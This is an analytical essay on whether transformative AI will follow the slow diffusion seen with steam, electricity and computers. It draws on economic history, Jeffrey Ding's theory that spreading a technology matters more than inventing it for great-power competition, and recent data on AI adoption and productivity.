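# Does transformative AI fit the slow-diffusion model of general-purpose technologies?

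## The slow-diffusion model and the two ways AI might break it

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples. Each took decades to change whole economies, and the common explanation is that people first had to rebuild workplaces, skills and institutions around it. The slow-diffusion model applies that explanation to new technologies in general. Economists, AI researchers and scholars of national power disagree about whether it will hold for AI.

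If the old pattern holds, governments, firms and workers have decades to adapt, and a country that builds the best AI system a year before its rivals gains little from its lead, because nobody can put the system to full use that quickly. If the pattern fails, there is less time to adapt and a one-year lead may matter a lot. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that labor policy can wait for visible effects only if disruption takes years. Sudden displacement could overwhelm retraining schemes, which take years to set up.

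Beliefs about speed also change what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people). Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the US government's normal processes.

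### What the terms mean

The standard definition of a general-purpose technology comes from the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg. Their paper *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992) lists three features. The technology is pervasive, meaning that many sectors use it as an input. It has inherent potential for technical improvement. It also has "innovational complementarities", meaning that improvements in the technology make research and development more productive in the sectors that use it. Jovanovic and Rousseau, who compared electricity with information technology, tied improvement to cost, so that a general-purpose technology should keep improving and getting cheaper to use.

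AI seems to qualify as a general-purpose technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), points to high and growing adoption, many related products such as coding assistants and chips, and rapid improvement in the core models.

But a technology could have all three features and still spread in five years, so calling AI a general-purpose technology does not establish that it will spread slowly. The case for slow diffusion has to rest on the historical record, which David (1989) was already using as a guide to how long computers might take, or on some mechanism that delays adoption. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe part of such a mechanism. The makers of the technology and its users each depend on the other's innovations. If they deal only through arm's-length market transactions, both innovate "too little, too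 late", and they may be slowed further because each side has difficulty forecasting what the other will develop.

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. *Background for Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Luke Muehlhauser's remark that the industrial revolution changed human welfare far more than the "2nd and 3rd industrial revolutions" did, which usually refer to the eras of electricity and computers. On that reading, AI as important as electricity would be a major general-purpose technology but not transformative AI. Because the term describes an effect rather than an ability, a highly capable system that nobody used would not count. The debate over diffusion is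 about how long the effect takes to appear after AI has the ability to produce it.

Four stages lie between the two, and people often blur them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate them in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025:

- Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation, or product development, turns those methods into things that people and firms can use.
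- Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the technology.
- Diffusion is the process by which use spreads through a population of people, firms or countries.

An adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and a given group using it. The dispute over the speed of diffusion concerns the spread of use, but writers on AI governance sometimes use "diffusion" to mean one actor's acquisition of an existing model, dataset or piece of code. In that sense, a state that stole a rival's model would have completed diffusion even if no office had changed how it worked.

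Adoption also differs from intensity of use, which is how much of an adopter's work the technology does. A lawyer who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as an adopter, and so does a lawyer who drafts every contract with it.

### The chain from invention to productivity

The slow-diffusion model has four stages. First, a new technology becomes available. Second, firms make complementary investments in the redesign, training, data, equipment and rules that the technology needs before it pays off. Third, they reorganize production around it. Finally, measured productivity rises.

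The two middle links cause the delay. IWB Blog's *The Economic Impact of Historically Transformative Technologies* (2019) quotes the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who wrote that such technologies require large intangible investments and "a fundamental rethinking of the organization of production itself". Statistics miss many of these investments. If a firm spends a year working out how to use a new machine, the statistics include the wages it paid but not what it learned. Factory electrification is the textbook case, with a delay of about forty years.

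Three claims tend to travel together under the name of slow diffusion:

1. Use spreads slowly.
2. Effects lag behind use.
3. Spreading a technology matters more than having it first.

They are separate, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. Generative AI in the United States shows how use can spread quickly while effects still lag. In August 2024, according to a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of US adults used it, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached 20% after three years. Yet most of these people used generative AI infrequently, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The corresponding gain in labor productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That is a quarter of the hours figure at both ends, so the estimate amounts to a simple product:

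productivity gain ≈ share of work hours that involve AI × gain per such hour

with the gain per hour at about 25%. The number of adopters does not appear in it. Adopters matter only through the hours they contribute, which is how a technology can be everywhere and still barely move the total.

The pattern still held in mid-2026. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis that June, found that adoption was growing rapidly among consumers and firms, though most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The effect on aggregate productivity growth appeared small, and they attributed the recent American pickup mainly to causes older than generative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that use has spread quickly. They argue that counting users ignores hours of use, and that a personal computer cost far more than access to a chatbot, so by intensity of use AI may have spread more slowly than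 the computer did. Whether adoption looks fast therefore depends heavily on whether one counts users or hours, and only hours are a factor in the product above.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has developed a theory of great-power competition from the claim that spreading a technology matters more than being first to invent it. That claim needs support of its own. A technology can bring some advantages before it changes the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. So a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) might matter to a rivalry while most firms carried on as before. Fast diffusion also would not automatically reward whoever came first. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it.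 If rivals could quickly put such a model to use, a lead in invention could bring very little advantage.

### Two ways the chain might break

Most arguments that AI will escape the old pattern rely on one of two proposals, and they attack different links.

One proposal is that AI will replace skilled workers instead of equipping them. Economists call it substitution when AI does a task in place of a worker, and augmentation when AI helps a worker do it. The extreme case of substitution is the drop-in remote worker, a hypothetical AI system that joins a firm as a remote employee would. Firms already know how to take on staff, and they have managers, job descriptions, shared files and ways of checking work. If an AI system fitted into these arrangements, a firm could adopt it without reorganizing production and would avoid much of the complementary investment.

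The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a blunt version of this to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. As *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* summarizes the exchange, Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse for what models cannot do, because hiring a person is much more of a hassle than onboarding an AI. Amodei answered that his company still has to do a lot of selling, and that adoption is fast but not infinitely fast. He has an obvious interest in AI spreading quickly, so this concession is more persuasive than it would be from a skeptic. Patel's point still partly holds, though, because when a firm declines to use AI for a job, an outsider often cannot tell whether the firm is slow or the AI is not good enough, and only the first explanation supports the slow-diffusion model.

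The other proposal is that AI could act as a strategic agent. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction. In this argument, a strategic agent could work on its own adoption by studying how a firm operates, writing the software that connects it to the firm's records, training the staff, and preparing the paperwork for the regulator. The complementary investment would still have to happen, but it would no longer depend on how fast people learn and plan. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is among those who expect something like this, while Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a tool and reject the idea that it will determine its own future.

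Either break could occur without the other. AI could take over a large share of office work while people made every decision about where to install it. An AI agent could also speed up the installation of software that only assists human workers.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI progress becoming explosive within a few years. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a later essay written jointly with the project's best-known critics, agrees that AI will be a normal technology before "strong AGI". The two sides disagree about what happens after that. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that present estimates of its limits no longer apply. If this is right, a slow start is not evidence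 against the project's view.

### Why present data may not settle it

Sarma and colleagues treat diffusion as one of three "cruxes", or questions that divide forecasters. The other two are whether current methods can reach AGI and how fast abilities will grow once AI matches people at key tasks. Language models drafted most of their review, and human researchers directed, checked and revised the work. Sarma and colleagues thank both Narayanan and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for feedback, which is some reassurance that the review describes both camps fairly.

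The review divides the path into capability (a system exists, probably inside the company that made it), deployment (people use it in products and workflows), and transformation (it measurably affects productivity, jobs, security or geopolitics). Much apparent disagreement disappears once these stages are separated. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major labor impact until 2045 may both be right. The review's "economic skeptics" roughly combine these views, since they may accept rapid technical progress and still expect economic transformation in the 2040s or later. AI could even advance rapidly inside laboratories while the wider economy hardly changed, and outsiders would then see little of that progress.

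How fast AI will spread remains disputed. Those who expect rapid diffusion note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but their main argument concerns later systems, which could adapt to each organization, learn on the job and remove obstacles to their own deployment. They add that competition between firms and between states would increase the pressure to adopt. Those who expect slow diffusion answer that it should be measured by deep integration rather than sign-ups. They say that integration is slowed by regulation, liability, change management, public opposition, and the need for robots and factories to do physical work.

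These positions are partly about different obstacles. A very capable AI system might well work out how a company's billing department runs, but it is much less clear how intelligence alone would speed up a licensing board or pour concrete.

Sarma and colleagues call the evidence mixed and suspect that more of the same kind will not settle the question, since both camps can accept it. Small aggregate effects would appear if integration were truly slow, but also early in the life of a technology that later proves transformative, as they did with electricity. Anyone who expects AI to arrange its own adoption can also say that today's tools provide no evidence about systems that do so. Sarma and colleagues conclude that an answer may require watching far more capable systems meet real barriers, or a theory of how much capability it takes to overcome them.

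This is right about aggregate statistics, but I think it is too pessimistic about smaller-scale evidence. Each proposed break depends on a mechanism that can show up in one firm or occupation long before it shows up in national accounts. If substitution removes the need to reorganize, firms that hand whole tasks to AI should see gains sooner than firms that give their staff the same AI as an aid.

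### What each kind of evidence can test

Historical cases cover the whole chain, over a long enough span to see how it ended. But they all involve machines that people had to install and run, so they test the slow-diffusion model for such machines and provide little evidence about either way AI might break it.

Economists instead assume in their models that AI can replace labor, and calculate what follows. The results depend heavily on bottleneck tasks, which AI does not speed up and which therefore limit the output of the whole process. Economists can use a model to identify which assumptions produce rapid growth, but they need observations to set the parameter values. Sarma and colleagues found no model with validated parameters that links capability to social transformation. There is even less to observe about AI that arranges its own adoption, so claims about it rest mostly on argument.

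Laboratory tests provide evidence on whether AI could replace a worker at all. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The reliability threshold matters more to an employer. This is the success rate above which giving AI a task without human checking costs less than keeping a person on it. Test scores can mislead. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that the exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, while much of a lawyer's most valuable work has no single correct answer to grade against.

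Trials inside firms come closer, because they measure the gain per hour among people doing their actual jobs. But the firms are usually organized much as they were before, so the trials miss any gains from reorganizing them. Surveys, official statistics and usage records show how many people use AI, for how many hours, and whether productivity has changed. They are the best test of whether use spreads slowly and effects lag, though they capture unmeasured investment poorly.

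Case reports can show which link delayed a particular deployment, but not how typical the delay was. AI laboratories are an especially useful case because they get the newest systems first and employ the people who understand them best. Ignorance of the technology would be hard to accept as the reason for a long lag there, but even if the lag were short, it might be longer at a hospital or a bank.

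Expert forecasts show how large a gap informed people expect between what AI can do and how much it is used, but nobody can yet check them against the outcome. Strategic analysis addresses the claim about being first. It depends on how long a lead lasts and how much a country can do with it while it lasts, and estimates of both have to come from the other evidence.

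## Economic history of steam, electricity and computers

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth for the next sixty years. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated steam's contribution using growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker among its sources. He counted the increase in steam equipment per worker and the efficiency gains from better engines. He found that steam contributed 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year before 1830, and that its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, roughly a century after Watt's patent.

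Crafts attributed much of the delay in steam's adoption to the engine itself rather than to firms being slow to learn how to use it. Early engines burned too much coal to be profitable in most trades, and more economical high-pressure engines became common only after about 1850.

American factories also took up steam gradually. It supplied 52% of their power for driving machinery in 1869 and 81% in 1899 (Devine, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, 1982). The switch from water to steam involved nothing like the changes in factory design that came with electricity, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). Manufacturers chose steam mainly for its direct cost and its availability in more places and seasons. Steam is therefore good evidence that a new technology can take a long time to mature, but much weaker evidence that the need to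 reorganize slows adoption.

### From line shafts to unit drive

Before electricity, most factories ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop every machine in a room.

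Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and the first factory motor probably ran a year later. Devine describes three ways in which manufacturers used motors:

- In line-shaft drive, the owner replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, belts and layout. One motor at a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms.
- In group drive, each of several smaller motors turned a short shaft for one group of machines.
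- In unit drive, every machine had its own motor, and the shafts disappeared.

The methods overlapped for decades. Group drive still had defenders in 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine kept line-shaft drive until 1962.

Devine's horsepower figures give the following shares of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories. Steam turbines and internal combustion engines make up the rest.

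| Year | Steam engines | Water power | Electric motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 | 52% | 48% | none |
| 1879 | 64% | 36% | none |
| 1889 | 78% | 21% | under 1% |
| 1899 | 81% | 13% | 5% |
| 1909 | 65% | 7% | 25% |
| 1919 | 39% | 3% | 53% |
| 1929 | 16% | 1% | 78% |
| 1939 | 8% | 1% | 86% |

This table does not distinguish motors that turned old line shafts from motors built into individual machines such as lathes (unit drive). Nobody collected comprehensive figures on which method factories used. Devine infers from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of the electric utilities that unit drive became predominant only after the First World War.

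### Why the first motors changed so little

Line-shaft drive was quick to install but could not save much money. The possible saving was a simple product:

saving in total cost = the input's share of total cost × the fraction of that input saved

Energy for driving machinery usually made up 0.5% to 3% of a product's cost. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, so the fuel saving was less than 1% of total cost.

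The large gains came from rearranging the factory. With unit drive, manufacturers could place machines in the order the work passed through them. They could run cranes through the space the shafts had filled, and a fault stopped only one machine. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia, summarized reports from manufacturers who had often obtained 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workforce. The typical gain was probably smaller, because these manufacturers were pleased enough with their results to describe them at engineering meetings.

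National figures also improved, though much later. Output per hour in American manufacturing rose by about 12% between 1909 and 1919, then by about 72% in the following decade. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Such widespread improvement suggests a cause that most factories shared.

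Electricity was probably not the only cause of the productivity surge of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and kept workers for longer. David and Wright attribute the surge to these changes and electrification together. The often-cited forty-year delay is therefore the time between the first factory motor and a boom that electricity only partly caused.

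Line-shaft drive resembles the drop-in remote worker in that the buyer replaced one component and left everything else alone. Its benefits were small, but firms that adopt AI without reorganizing could gain more, because the savings depend on the replaced component's share of total costs. If wages make up 60% of a firm's costs and AI does the same work for half the price, the firm would cut its total costs by 30% before it redesigned anything. Electricity's history is therefore a better guide to AI that helps with a small part of the work than to AI that replaces the worker.

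### The causes of the delay, and which of them AI faces

Factories adopted electric power slowly in large part because their old equipment still worked. Owners had already paid for their steam engines and shafting, so replacing them made sense only if the entire cost of a new system was lower than the cost of running the old one. Between 1899 and 1909, manufacturers added about 4.1 million horsepower of electric motors, but they also added 4.0 million horsepower of steam engines that drove machinery directly. Steam capacity fell sharply only in the 1920s, when a favorable investment climate encouraged firms to build new plants.

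AI that arrives over existing networks mostly avoids this obstacle. Offices already have computers and connections, and wages are a running cost that an employer can stop paying. Old software is a closer parallel to the old factory. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) describes companies that bought personal computers and used them to imitate the terminals of their existing mainframes. A hospital that depends on an old records system could similarly confine AI to a minor role.

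Buildings and machines also needed redesign. Once the shafts were gone, a factory could have a single story and lighter walls, but few owners would rebuild for that reason alone. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their range to unit drive, but a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as only a trend. Of the causes of electricity's delay, the need to redesign work most clearly applies to AI. Firms can adopt AI without rebuilding their premises, but they may still have to decide who checks its work, who is responsible for mistakes, and which steps they no longer need.

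Skills were also scarce, because few people knew how to lay out a factory without shafts. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free. The new factories also needed workers who could read, calculate and learn a succession of routines, and David and Wright link America's success partly to the spread of high schools. People can give AI instructions in ordinary language, which reduces the training users need. Employers would still need people who understood the work well enough to reorganize it and notice errors, unless AI could do that too.

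The electric grid took decades to build. In 1909, factories generated power on site for 64% of their motor capacity. By 1919, they bought power from utilities for 57% of it. Small firms that could not afford a generator had no electricity until a utility reached them. Firms that want AI rarely face this problem because they already have internet access. However, suppliers must build data centers and find electricity for them, and a shortage could raise prices or limit use.

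Electricity also stayed expensive for decades. David reports that its real price fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year between 1912 and 1920. Access to a chatbot is already cheap, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted when they compared it with the personal computer. Cost could matter more for agents that work for hours on one task, because they use much more computation.

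AI thus seems largely free of the delays caused by old plant and by grid construction, and partly free of those caused by price and skills. This can't be turned into a number of years, because nobody has divided the forty years among the causes, which also reinforced one another. For instance, cheap utility power made new factories more attractive, and new factories were the easiest places to install unit drive.

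With some of the obstacles gone, British factories adopted electric power faster than American ones had, but their productivity grew more slowly. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board only in 1926, and Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British factories had essentially caught up with American ones in their use of electric power. David and Wright think Britain could move quickly because it did not have to repeat America's mistakes. But productivity in British manufacturing, measured against inputs of both labor and capital, grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, compared with more than 5% in America during the 1920s. Britain's economy was in worse condition generally, so the comparison cannot isolate the contribution of schools or management.

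### Computers and the Solow paradox

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this mismatch the Solow paradox. American total factor productivity, which is output relative to combined inputs of labor and capital, grew by about 1.4% a year between 1929 and 1966. From 1966 to 1989 it grew by 0.04% a year, even as businesses bought more and more computers.

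*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) answered Solow with the history of electrification, arguing that economists had looked for the productivity gains from computers too early. An observer in 1900 could have made Solow's remark about dynamos, the generators that supplied electric power. Electricity then lit 3% of American homes and drove less than 5% of factory machinery, and both figures took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. David's later work added a similar measure for computers, which provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses obtained from their durable equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990.

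The economist Daniel Sichel offered a simpler explanation. Computers and software were still such a small part of the economy that even very rapid growth in their numbers could add only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual output growth. This explanation does not depend on a delay from reorganization, but it also does not explain why productivity growth had collapsed. Jack Triplett objected that electricity's timetable was irrelevant to computers because the price of computing had fallen far faster than the price of electricity. David disputed the price comparison. He also cautioned that the resemblance between the two histories might be a coincidence and did not prove that a productivity surge was coming.

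According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, annual growth in output per hour in American private business rose from about 1.5% in the first half of the 1990s to about 2.5% from 1995 to 1998. Growth slowed again in the mid-2000s. Some of the increase came from the companies that made computers and chips, whose gains did not require their customers to reorganize. The national figures are consistent with David's account but cannot establish it.

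*Computing Productivity* (2003), by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, provides more direct evidence from 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. The benefits from computers were about what one would expect from an ordinary investment when measured over one year, but up to five times as large over five to seven years. Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that firms had also been investing in new processes, training and organization, which took time to raise productivity. The comparison does not completely rule out other explanations. Well-managed firms might buy more computers and become more productive for separate reasons, and errors in the data tend to hide short-run effects more than long-run ones.

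One of their earlier case studies, in *Beyond Computation* (2000), shows how the delay could arise. A manufacturer of medical products bought flexible, computer-controlled machines so that it could switch quickly between products. Its workers had learned on the old equipment to avoid stopping a machine, and they ran the new machines the same way. The company got the gains it wanted only when it moved the equipment to a new site with young employees without the old habits. Brynjolfsson later helped turn the general idea into the productivity J-curve, a model in which unmeasured investment first lowers measured productivity and later raises it.

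David blames part of the disappointment on the personal computer's generality. The machine could do many things, so each office had to work out its own uses and then maintain the equipment, choose formats and store the files. Preparing to write a letter could take up the time the computer saved. Chatbots are at least as general, which gives some reason to expect the same problem.

### Shorter lags between countries

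In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries, using data from 1820 to 2003. Records of first use are often missing, so they inferred each adoption lag from the shape of the later growth in use. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag was much shorter for newer technologies.

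In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri examined 25 technologies over two centuries, separating when each technology arrived in a country from how intensively it was used there. They found that poor countries' lag behind rich ones in adopting new technologies had shrunk, but the gap in how much they used them had grown.

AI fits the trend toward shorter adoption lags, since anyone with an internet connection can try a new model within days of its release. This weakens the claim that use spreads slowly, if "use" means that some people in a country have started using the technology. It has much less bearing on how long productivity takes to rise. American factories began using electric motors about a year after Edison first sold power, and nearly all of the delay in productivity gains came afterward. AI could also be adopted quickly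 and still take a long time to raise productivity.

The trend toward shorter lags also comes from comparing different technologies. Mobile phones and the internet spread faster than steamships, but people could benefit from a phone without reorganizing a business around it. AI could have a lag as short as the phone's when people use it to answer questions, and a much longer one when a bank uses it to approve loans.

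### How far the precedents reach

Steam, electricity and computers are only three cases, and their delays appear to have had different causes. For steam, the delay lasted until engines improved. Electrification involved extensive reorganization but also faced several other obstacles. For computers, the evidence that reorganization explains the delay is clearest at the firm level. Adding more cases would not necessarily help. Some economists' lists of general-purpose technologies run from the waterwheel to the laser, and David and Wright worry that history may be too short to contain so many revolutions.

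Historians also chose these cases because the technologies eventually transformed the economy. The sample leaves out inventions that looked just as promising but never had that effect, so it cannot show how often a disappointing start leads to a boom.

The most important limit is that people had to do all the reorganizing. Detroit Edison could help its customers adopt electric motors faster by sending engineers, but it had a limited number of engineers, and the motors could not do the engineers' work.

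## Historical comparison of great powers: inventing against spreading

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that which country gains most from a new technology depends largely on which has the engineers to fit it into ordinary workplaces. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) compares the leading economies across three industrial revolutions. Ding (2021) had already set out the theory in an Oxford doctoral thesis, before the argument over ChatGPT began.

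Ding's question is narrower than the book's title suggests. He asks how technology, if it drove Britain's rise, gave the country its lead in productivity. He told ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, that he does not claim to explain the whole of that rise.

### Two accounts of how technology shifts power

According to the older explanation, the leading-sector account, a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries and collecting monopoly profits until its rivals catch up. Ding told ITIF (2024), a technology think tank in Washington, that his argument is almost completely the opposite.

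| | Leading-sector account | Ding's account |
|---|---|---|
| When the impact comes | Early, in the brief window before rivals copy the innovation | Decades later, after users have adapted to the technology |
| Which phase gives the advantage | Innovation | Diffusion |
| How many industries gain | A few | Most of the economy |

Both accounts can cover the same technology. A leading-sector theorist would ask which country invented and exported the best electrical equipment, while Ding would ask which country's factories, shops and offices used it.

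Ding argues that no country can monopolize all the innovations in something as broad as electricity, so rivals differ mainly in how well they use it. He attributes that difference to what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training systems that widen the base of engineering skills a technology needs. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says these systems relieve shortages of talent and pass information between the makers of a technology and the industries that apply it. This exchange of information addresses the coordination problem that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described. Engineers also turn the experience of early users into standard procedures, which makes adoption easier for the next firm.

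### The three historical cases

In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an interview with the Economic Innovation Group, Ding attributes Britain's advantage in the first industrial revolution to average technical literacy among people who needed to know applied mechanics. Mechanics' institutes taught them in night lectures, and mechanization spread through many trades. The leading-sector account instead credits Britain's dominance of invention in industries such as cotton textiles, but Ding points out that France was also producing many of the major breakthroughs. In interviews he pairs this period with the steam engine, although his case is stronger for mechanization in general, because Crafts estimates that steam had almost no effect on British productivity before 1830.

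Ding dates the second industrial revolution from 1870 to 1913 and finds that the United States took the lead in productivity, even though Germany seemed better placed to win. Germany dominated the chemical industry, and its scientists were so far ahead that the best American chemistry students went there for their doctorates. But American manufacturers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, and American colleges trained a wider base of mechanical engineers. Machine tools fit the timing of the American lead better than electricity does, since most American factory machinery still ran on steam in 1909.

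Ding's argument has to depend on how many people had the engineering skills that the general-purpose technology required. Germany had excellent scientific and technical education, so better education alone cannot explain which country won. The number of people with those specific skills is harder to measure a century later than the general level of education.

By the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and some semiconductor components, and prominent commentators expected it to overtake the United States. But its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. Ding's most telling evidence is that Japan's total factor productivity grew about as fast as America's in industries that produced information and communications technology, but lagged far behind in industries that used information technology intensively. A theory based only on the producing industries would not account for this lag.

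Ding connects the lag to training. Japan's education ministry tried to control the software engineering curriculum, while American universities set their own courses. The United States also attracted foreign software engineers, whereas Japan's immigration rules kept most out.

Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* in *Asia Policy*, and Ding replied. One reviewer, David Kang, thinks Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States. By his estimate, Japan had about a third of America's population, so it would have needed three times America's GDP per person to have an economy of the same size. He also blames political complacency and a failure to reform.

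Ding answers that Japan had about half of America's population, and that power depends on efficiency as well as size. In the early 1990s Japan's GDP per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total GDP at 71%, so he considers Japan's challenge real. This addresses Kang's point about population, but Ding does not reply to the point about reform. Japanese service firms might have been slow to computerize because they faced little pressure to change, in which case more software engineers would not have helped much.

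The book also statistically compares software engineering education and computerization across a larger group of countries. Ding told EIG that patents and research spending predict long-run productivity growth less well than signs of diffusion, such as the number of books published on a technical subject. The Soviet Union fits this pattern. In 1970 it spent a larger share of national output on research and development than any other country, but it could not spread the results through its economy.

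Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, accept that Japan strongly supports the diffusion explanation over the leading-sector one. They object that Ding does not specify in advance which training institutions work, so a reader may judge institutions to be good only because diffusion followed. Ding concedes in his reply that he gives no precise design. He writes that the institutions changed from night lectures to computer science degrees, and only their function stayed the same.

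This weakens the skill explanation more than the finding about diffusion. An observer in 1985 could have recorded Japan's centralized curriculum and strict immigration rules, but would have needed an independent reason to think they mattered more than, say, competition among service firms. The three cases therefore support the claim that spreading a technology can matter more than inventing it, at least for national productivity, but they are less persuasive about why one country spreads it faster than another.

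### China's "diffusion deficit" and the AI marathon

Ding argues that analysts overrate China's position in AI because they look at innovation. In 2024 he told EIG that China was close to or ahead of the United States on highly cited papers, patents and some tests of language models. He calls its weakness in spreading technology a "diffusion deficit". In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he bases this judgment on regulatory obstacles and China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies. For example, Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

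He also counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021. China had 29 and the United States had 159. He set the bar low because he wanted to know how many places can train an average AI engineer, not which country has the best laboratory.

Ding concludes that the United States is preparing for the wrong contest. His RAND paper, *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), describes how national security circles picture a sprint that will be decided in the next few years, when one country introduces artificial general intelligence. Ding proposes a "diffusion marathon" and a national strategy for running it. Elsewhere he has recommended more support for community colleges, more internships that link students to industry, and openness to skilled immigrants. He thinks export controls on AI chips rest on the leading-sector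 idea that a country can stay ahead by keeping its innovations from leaking out.

Others agree that diffusion decides the contest but think China is winning. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in deployment, with AI in its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. In a working paper summarized by the HBS AI Institute at Harvard, Meg Rithmire and Hao Chen describe a "diffusion-forward" Chinese strategy that treats AI as an input into production.

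Part of the disagreement is over what to count. A government can order a port to install AI, but Ding is more interested in whether a small firm in a county town in Qinghai uses it. He told China Leadership Monitor that central direction works for high-speed rail but much less well for technologies that small and medium-sized businesses must choose to adopt. His own evidence is indirect, though, because he uses cloud computing and university research to predict AI adoption. In a 2026 interview with the bank UBS, he said that Chinese companies are less willing to pay for language models. He recommended tracking job postings and the volume of text and other data that models process, and warned against surveys that ask firms whether they are "using AI".

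Daniel Drezner raises a more basic problem in the *Asia Policy* reviews. Ding's advice is useful only if people can identify a general-purpose technology before it has transformed the economy, and Drezner doubts that they can. Nanotechnology once looked like a candidate. Ding replies that patents give an early, imperfect signal. Patents that cite machine learning come from a much wider range of technical fields than patents that cite biotechnology.

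Drezner also finds the book "devoid of politics" and notes that few politicians plan for gains that take decades to appear. Ding accepts that the politics of diffusion needs more study. The benefits of diffusion are spread across so many people that no concentrated group lobbies for it. The 2022 US CHIPS and Science Act promised money for semiconductor factories and for training scientists and engineers. According to Ding, the factories received far more of the money, and received it faster.

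### Ding on artificial general intelligence

Ding has briefly addressed the possibility that AI will break the historical pattern. In the EIG interview, he said it was reasonable to think that AI might be different because AI systems could help build better ones. He still expected diffusion to take decades, because people would have to monitor the systems and organizations would have to adapt. He described his historical comparison and the view from inside the AI laboratories as two perspectives, and said neither was definitively right.

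Ding was less accommodating in May 2026, when Anthropic published a paper on competition with China claiming that a state could field a new military AI capability "in weeks, not years". In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, he points out that people in AI governance have told him since 2017 that artificial general intelligence is two years away. That is a good reason to distrust the predicted date, but it has no bearing on how fast such a system would spread once it existed.

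Ding gives the example of a software project at OpenAI in which three engineers set out to build a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and their main job became designing the environment the AI agents worked in and the feedback that guided them. Ding infers that if three people at an AI company had to reorganize this much, an entire economy or military would need a long time to do the same. He thinks AI may take ten years or more to affect national power.

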